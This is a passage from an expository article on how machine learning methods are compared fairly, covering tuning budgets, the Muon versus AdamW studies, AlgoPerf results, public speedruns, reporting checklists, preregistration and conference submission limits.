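Suppose method A scored 70, 71, 72 and 73 with four configurations, and method B scored 60, 66, 72 and 80. Drawing two of a method's four scores with replacement has 16 possible outcomes. The highest score is the better of the two draws in seven outcomes, the second-highest in five, the third-highest in three and the lowest in one. B's expected best score is therefore (7 × 80 + 5 × 72 + 3 × 66 + 60) / 16, or about 73.6. The last two columns use a correction explained below.

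| Tries | A | B | A, corrected | B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.5 | 69.5 | 71.5 | 69.5 |
| 2 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 72.3 | 75.0 |
| 4 | 72.6 | 77.1 | 73.0 | 80.0 |

A is the better choice for someone with time for one try, and B is better for someone with time for two or more. Readers couldn't learn this from a paper that gave only the top scores, 73 and 80.

Dodge and colleagues found the same pattern with real methods. For the task of judging how positive a sentence is, they tried 50 random configurations each of logistic regression, a simple weighted-sum classifier, and a convolutional network. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than about ten tries, and the network did better with more. Measuring the budget in time instead of tries would keep logistic regression ahead for longer, because its fifty runs took 78 seconds on an ordinary processor, as long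 as two runs of the network on a graphics card.

The curve can also show roughly how much tuning went into older results. In a 2018 comparison of methods for judging whether one sentence follows from another, a baseline that counts shared words needed about two random tries to match its published accuracy, while the newly proposed method needed about twenty. Matching the published score of BiDAF, a well-known question-answering model, took 55 tries, or 18 days of computing on one graphics card. The published results may have taken fewer tries, since an experienced person can find good settings faster than random search.

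Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the formula underestimates the expected best score for any n above one, because it allows the same score to be drawn twice, which wastes a try. They corrected this by averaging the best score over all sets of n different scores. In the example, the correction for two tries adds 0.2 points to A and 1.4 to B. The error is larger for the method whose scores vary more, so it can reverse a ranking. In one of their simulations with 25 scores per method, the original formula wrongly ranked a simpler network above an LSTM for budgets of 20 to 25 tries.

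The correction makes the estimate more variable. In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable’s Maximum*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues compared three ways of estimating the curve and found that the unbiased one varied the most. At the far right of the curve, where n equals N, the unbiased estimate is just the highest score observed, which may have been lucky. An author who wants to estimate the expected best score from 20 tries should therefore run many more than 20.

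Drawing the curve requires no extra training, because the author has already done the runs. But the formula doesn't apply to tuning by hand, where the tries aren't independent. It also leaves out the time the author spent narrowing the search space beforehand, which may be months.

A comparison between methods with different tuning budgets can still be informative if the method with the smaller budget wins, since more tuning would only have helped it. If the method with the larger budget wins, either the method or the extra tuning could be the reason. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom gave one LSTM about 1,500 tuning tries, so a new model that beats it after 50 tries has passed a hard test, but one that loses might only need more tuning.

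### Equal data, equal time and equal tuning

Researchers can also disagree about which resource to hold equal. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on two language models, with 17.7 and 33.6 million weights, and on two image tasks, both using a network with 2.7 million weights. One image task had the same number of training images in every category, while in the other the largest category had about 100 times as many as the smallest.

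They gave each optimizer 23 configurations per task, chose the best using one seed, then trained it with five new seeds. They also fixed every model and analysis rule before looking at the test set. The table shows how much lower Muon's loss was than AdamW's. A negative number means AdamW did better.

| Task | Average loss, equal data (%) | Average loss, equal time (%) | Final loss, equal time (%) |
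|---|---|---|---|
| Language, 17.7 million weights | 3.3 | −7.0 | −3.6 |
| Language, 33.6 million weights | 4.5 | −3.4 | −0.7 |
| Images, equal categories | 17.0 | 19.7 | 39.7 |
| Images, unequal categories | 22.4 | 22.3 | 41.1 |

Muon won all four comparisons at equal data and had a lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs. At equal time, AdamW had the lower average loss on both language models. Its lead in final loss on the larger model could be due to chance, since the 95% interval, from −1.6% to 0.2%, includes zero.

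Muon did worse in the comparison by training time because its updates were slow. They took 56 to 70% of the training time, compared with 6 to 9% for AdamW, and Muon processed less than half as much data per second. This probably would not happen with a large model. Muon's matrix calculations take the same time for every update, however much text the update is based on, and these language models were trained on only 4,096 tokens per update. Wen, Hall and colleagues used at least 400,000, and found that matrix methods took at most about 10% longer per step.

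The equal-data result also rests on limited evidence. The language models trained on about 20 million tokens, roughly one per weight for the smaller model, while the Chinchilla rule recommends about 20 per weight. Akhtar and colleagues also chose every configuration by its loss at equal data, so other settings might have done better under a time limit.

They then asked how much a user would lose by trying fewer configurations. They put the 23 configurations in random order 10,000 times and compared the best of the first few with the best of all 23:

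| Configurations available | Average shortfall, AdamW (%) | Average shortfall, Muon (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.52 | 13.66 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 1.69 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.67 |

With one random configuration, Muon's extra shortfall of about six points is larger than its whole advantage on the language tasks at equal data. This comparison is rough because the shortfalls are averages that include the image tasks, but it suggests that someone who can't tune at all might do better with AdamW. With five configurations, the difference falls to little more than one point. These figures depend on which 23 configurations the researchers picked for each optimizer. Including more bad settings for Muon would have made it look harder to tune.

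### Choosing the configuration

Two researchers can use the same search space, budget and runs and still report very different gains. *When do complex-valued neural networks help?* (Kumar, 2026) shows how this happens. Complex-valued networks calculate with complex numbers, which can represent both the strength and timing of a wave, so they seem well suited to radio signals. Kumar compared one with several ordinary networks at identifying three types of radio signal, using 16 configurations and six seeds.

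Under the first rule, Kumar found the complex network's best configuration and used it for the ordinary networks as well. Under the second, Kumar gave each type of network its own best configuration.

| Rule | Complex network (%) | Best ordinary network (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the complex network's best configuration | 72.9 | 50.0 | 22.9 |
| Each network uses its own best configuration | 72.9 | 70.5 | 2.5 |

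The shared configuration had a learning rate of about 0.024. With ordinary networks, the first training step at this rate was sometimes so large that many units got stuck at zero. Three of the nine runs that Kumar monitored never recovered and ended up giving each of the three answers a probability of one third. In a follow-up with artificial signals, four of nine runs failed at the high learning rate and none failed at a rate ten times lower.

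Kumar considers both rules legitimate because they measure different things. The second measures how well each network can perform after tuning, which is what most readers will take a reported gain to mean. The first measures how well the networks perform with a shared configuration. It is a one-sided test of robustness, though, because that configuration was chosen for the complex network. A fairer version would also run the complex network with the ordinary network's best configuration.

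Researchers need to report their rule for choosing settings next to the result, much as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz asked people who propose domain generalization methods to specify one. Kumar's two rules don't account for lucky runs, so researchers also need to repeat paired comparisons, as Bouthillier and colleagues did.

### AlgoPerf

AlgoPerf is a public benchmark that tries to control many of these choices. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the benchmark's first competition, which drew 18 entries from ten teams. Every entry had to train the same eight networks on identical machines, for tasks such as translation, speech recognition and reconstructing medical scans. Entrants could change the optimizer, the batch size and the order of the data, but not the networks.

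The organizers measured how long each entry took to reach a fixed validation score on each task. An entry that ran out of time got no credit for that task. To combine the tasks, they calculated the fraction that an entry completed within τ times the fastest entry's time, then averaged this fraction over a range of τ. If τ runs from 1 to 4, an entry that is fastest on half the tasks and takes twice as long as the fastest entry on the other half scores 0.83. If it never reaches the validation score on the other half, it scores 0.5.

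The competition had two rules for tuning:

- In the external-tuning contest, each team submitted a search space or a list of five configurations. The organizers tried five configurations on every task and counted the fastest. They repeated this five times with new seeds and took the median.
- In the self-tuning contest, an entry had to work without any outside tuning. It could use one fixed configuration everywhere or adjust its settings during training, but the clock kept running while it did so.

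Both rules make the inventor responsible for the search space. An inventor who recommends too wide a range will waste most of the five tries, and an inventor who recommends a narrow range has to find one that suits all the tasks.

A version of Shampoo that divides its matrix calculations among several chips won the external-tuning contest. It trained about 28% faster on average than the baseline, a variant of AdamW with Nesterov momentum called NAdamW. This is good evidence that a mathematically elaborate optimizer can be worth using even after counting its slower steps and its tuning. It won by being reliable across the eight tasks. It was the fastest on only two of them, and on translation it took more than twice as long as the fastest entry.

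In the self-tuning contest, only Schedule-Free AdamW beat the baseline, with an average speedup of about 8%. Such averages are a little misleading, because the calculation treats an entry that missed a target as if it had reached it just after the deadline. One entry came third by this measure although it got credit for only half of the tasks.

Timing the entries was also difficult because PyTorch and JAX, the two programming systems entrants could use, initially differed in speed by up to 60% on the same task. The organizers had to rewrite parts of the benchmark to bring most differences below 12%. Even with these changes, an entry's running time depends on how the method was programmed as well as on the method itself.

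### What a tuned entry can hide

Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, report newer AlgoPerf results for 13 self-tuning entries on nine tasks, which now include a language model. Each entry used the same configuration on every task, except for the batch size. Schedule-Free AdamW won again, reaching the target on six of the nine tasks.

The second-place entry was nominally AdEMAMix. Its settings phased in that optimizer's slow momentum term over 500,000 steps, but the tasks were designed for about 8,000 to 113,000 steps. The term therefore had almost no effect, and the entry was in practice a well-tuned AdamW. A version that did use the term came twelfth.

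The targets had a large effect on the ranking:

| Entry | Score | Rank | Rank with targets 10% easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule-Free AdamW (PyTorch) | 0.568 | 1 | 3 |
| AdEMAMix, in effect AdamW | 0.519 | 2 | 7 |
| Muon (PyTorch) | 0.423 | 6 | 4 |
| Muon (JAX) | 0.285 | 10 | 9 |
| AdEMAMix, with slow momentum | 0.246 | 12 | 2 |

The real AdEMAMix rose from twelfth to second because it had narrowly missed several targets. A 10% change loosens the target much more on some tasks than on others, so the new ranking is no more correct than the original. But a method that nearly reaches a target may still be useful, and it gets no credit for that under the official score.

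The two Muon entries show how much a method's rank can depend on its settings. The researchers started with the JAX entry and changed one thing at a time. Moving to PyTorch added 0.012 to its score, and sharing the matrix calculations among chips added 0.017. Using the PyTorch entry's hyperparameters added 0.109, which was most of the difference between the two entries.

They also ran 100 random configurations of four optimizers on all nine tasks. They scored each run by dividing the time allowed by the time taken to reach the target, so a higher score is better. For some runs that did not reach the target, they extrapolated the time.

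| Optimizer | Best single configuration for all tasks | Best configuration for each task | Share of performance kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 0.99 | 1.51 | 66 |
| DiLoCo | 0.79 | 1.28 | 61 |
| Muon | 0.93 | 1.97 | 47 |
| AdEMAMix | 0.58 | 1.40 | 42 |

Muon is the best choice for someone who can tune it for every task, and NAdamW is best for someone who needs one configuration for all tasks. This result, like the study by Akhtar and colleagues, suggests that Muon can outperform AdamW but needs more tuning.

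### Public speedruns

A speedrun is a race to train a model to a fixed level of performance. Anyone can enter, and competitors publish their code so that the next entrant can start from the current record. The best-known example, modded-nanogpt, uses a small language model. Speedruns address the problem of weak baselines because a new method has to beat a record that rivals have already worked hard to improve.

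The main contest allows entrants to change the network and the optimizer together. As Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues point out, this makes it hard to tell which change produced a gain, and a method that wins a short race may not keep its lead in a longer one. A separate track, which Wen, Dang and colleagues used in their study of Hyperball, fixes the model and data and counts training steps:

| Optimizer | Steps to reach a loss of about 3.28 |
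|---|---|
| AdamW | 5,625 |
| Muon | 3,325 |
| NorMuon, a variant of Muon | 3,250 |
| A variant of SOAP with Hyperball | 3,125 |

These figures make Muon look 1.7 times as fast as AdamW, but Wen, Hall and colleagues found that no optimizer they tested was more than 1.4 times as fast. Part of the difference may come from the baseline, because the AdamW figure comes from a single run, while the Muon entry had been tuned. Competitors in a speedrun have good reason to improve the leading entry but little reason to improve one that is 2,500 steps behind, so the top entry is a strong baseline but those at the bottom may be weak. Counting steps also makes an optimizer with slow steps look better than it is.

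A contest that recognizes only new records looks a little like the Ladder but doesn't offer the same protection, because competitors can see every validation score on their own machines.

### The search space and the cost of testing

None of these rules determines what a fair search space is. In AlgoPerf's own tuning experiment, the researchers sampled DiLoCo's main learning rate from a range in which the highest value was only about three times the lowest. For NAdamW the highest value was 500 times the lowest, and for Muon 1,000 times. Only 1% of DiLoCo's random configurations failed badly, compared with 70% for NAdamW and 71% for Muon. DiLoCo may well be easy to tune, but almost any optimizer would look easy to tune if someone had already narrowed its range to good values.

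Automatic search doesn't solve this. Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025), in *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?*, argue that it replaces the problem of finding good settings with the problem of finding a good search space, which still depends on expert judgment. They tested learning-rate-free optimizers such as Prodigy on AlgoPerf's tasks. These optimizers did poorly with their inventors' recommended defaults for the other settings. After the researchers searched for values that worked across all the tasks, the best optimizers came close to NAdamW but remained slightly behind. A published default may only work well for the tasks in the original paper.

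Authors can at least report how they arrived at their ranges and how many earlier runs they did. They can also check whether the best setting lies at the edge of a range, as Choi and colleagues did. Dodge and colleagues doubt that any simple rule can make such comparisons fair, because nobody can measure how much past experience has improved the ranges for a popular method, so they focus on getting authors to report what they did.

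Careful comparisons also take a lot of computing time. Scoring one entry in AlgoPerf's external-tuning contest took about 3,469 hours, or nearly five months, on a machine with eight graphics cards. Scoring the whole competition took about 49,240 hours. The organizers have since reduced the computing time by dropping the extra versions of tasks that they had used to catch overfitting, and they proposed three repetitions instead of five. Dropping the extra versions had little effect on the ranking, but entrants may have avoided overfitting only because they knew they would be tested on them.

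If reviewers required this much testing, few university groups could publish a new optimizer. Groups could share the cost, as in the AlgoPerf competition, where the organizers paid for the scoring, so a small team needed only enough computing to develop its entry. Small groups can also test small models, as Akhtar and colleagues did on a single graphics card, as long as they do not assume the ranking will hold for large ones.

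### Checklists and ablations

A checklist asks authors to report the information that readers need to judge a comparison. Dodge and colleagues drew one up and applied it to 50 random papers with experiments from EMNLP 2018, a leading conference on language processing:

| Information reported | Share of papers (%) |
|---|---|
| How the data were split | 92 |
| Best hyperparameters | 74 |
| Code | 30 |
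| Validation accuracy | 24 |
| Number of configurations tried | 10 |
| Limits of the search space | 8 |

No paper included everything on the list. Most gave the winning settings, which help others reproduce a result, but few gave enough information to tell whether the comparison was fair.

Checklists seem to change what authors report. Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, found that the share of accepted NeurIPS papers with code rose from under half in 2018 to about three-quarters in 2019. The conference introduced a checklist that year but also began encouraging authors to submit code, so the checklist may explain only part of the increase. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, studied 10,405 checklist responses from language-processing conferences and found that authors reported hyperparameters and validation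 results more often after the conferences introduced the checklist.

Better reporting does not guarantee better experiments, and a ticked box for "baseline tuned" reveals little. A neglected baseline is harder to hide when researchers must also list the number of tries and the range of each setting on the checklist.

Ablations address Lipton and Steinhardt's complaint about misplaced credit. The researcher removes one part of a method and measures how much worse the method performs. The result can depend on the other settings. In AlgoPerf's tests of Muon, sharing the matrix calculations among chips improved the result by 0.017 with one set of hyperparameters and 0.040 with another. A part may also look essential only because the researcher kept the settings that suited the full method. Retuning each reduced version would fix this, but an ablation of five parts would then need five more hyperparameter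 searches.

### Preregistration and refutations

In preregistration, researchers write down their methods, search spaces and planned analysis before they run the experiment. This prevents them from dropping a dataset because the new method did badly on it. In a stronger version, the registered report, reviewers accept or reject the plan before anyone knows the result, so acceptance doesn't depend on the new method winning.

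Psychology has the best evidence that reviewing studies before their results are known changes the findings. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that 96% of ordinary papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports. Some of this gap may exist because researchers choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses or for replications. In machine learning, workshops at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021 reviewed proposals this way, but the practice has not become standard.

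One objection to registering a plan in advance is that machine learning researchers learn by trying things, and the plan would stop them from following up a surprise. Another is that many experiments are so quick that an author could run them first and register the plan afterwards. Both objections are stronger when researchers are inventing a method than when they are testing one. A large comparison of existing methods takes months, and researchers can plan it in advance. Akhtar and colleagues fixed their analysis before opening the test set, though they did not register it publicly.

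Other proposals aim to make criticism easier to publish. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2025 that machine learning conferences should have a track for refutations and critiques. Workshops such as *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* already accept negative results, and the RecSys conference has a reproducibility track. These venues give researchers a reason to check published claims, work that otherwise earns little credit.

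A refutation can be as unfair as the paper it criticizes, because a critic who wants a method to fail can neglect to tune it. A conference track that accepted only refutations would also add to the publication bias among re-evaluations. A conference could avoid this by accepting plans for replications before the results are known and publishing the results either way.

### Submission limits

Some conferences have also tried to reduce the number of papers, so that reviewers have more time for each one. For its 2027 conference, ICLR limited each author to 20 submissions and allowed each only one submission that had no author qualified to review. About 20% of submissions to the previous conference had no author qualified to review. The organizers rejected a quarter of these without review, and the rest were accepted at about half the rate of papers with an author on the program committee.

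The limit of 20 papers affects very few people, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it the year before. The organizers find it hard to imagine anyone contributing meaningfully to that many, but they didn't want to hurt junior researchers whose supervisors put their names on everything. They also admit that the other limit could encourage inexperienced authors to add a qualified reviewer who did none of the work.

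The conference kept growing despite the limits. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, report that the number of reviewed papers rose 115%, from 18,791 to 40,458, though it might have risen even more without the limits. Each paper had about three reviews by early November, compared with about four in earlier years.

Arbuzov and colleagues object that such limits change how many papers arrive but not how reviewers' scores lead to a decision. In their simulations, restoring the earlier number of reviews would have raised the share of accepted papers that belonged in the top 32% from 58.5% to only 60.8%. These figures depend on their model of how scores relate to quality, and they favor a redesigned process of their own.

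In a 2026 *Position* paper on improving peer review, Shaochen Zhong suspects that limits on submissions per author mostly change whose names appear on papers. At ICLR 2025, the most prolific author was listed on 42 submissions, but nobody was first author on more than seven. An author over the limit could remove their name from some papers, and their colleagues would submit them anyway. Zhong acknowledges having no direct evidence of this.

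Fewer submissions would only indirectly make comparisons fairer. An author limited to fewer papers might use more computing on each one, but could use all of it to tune the new method. Reviewers would have more time to check whether the baseline was tuned as thoroughly, but they can do this only if the paper reports how it was tuned.
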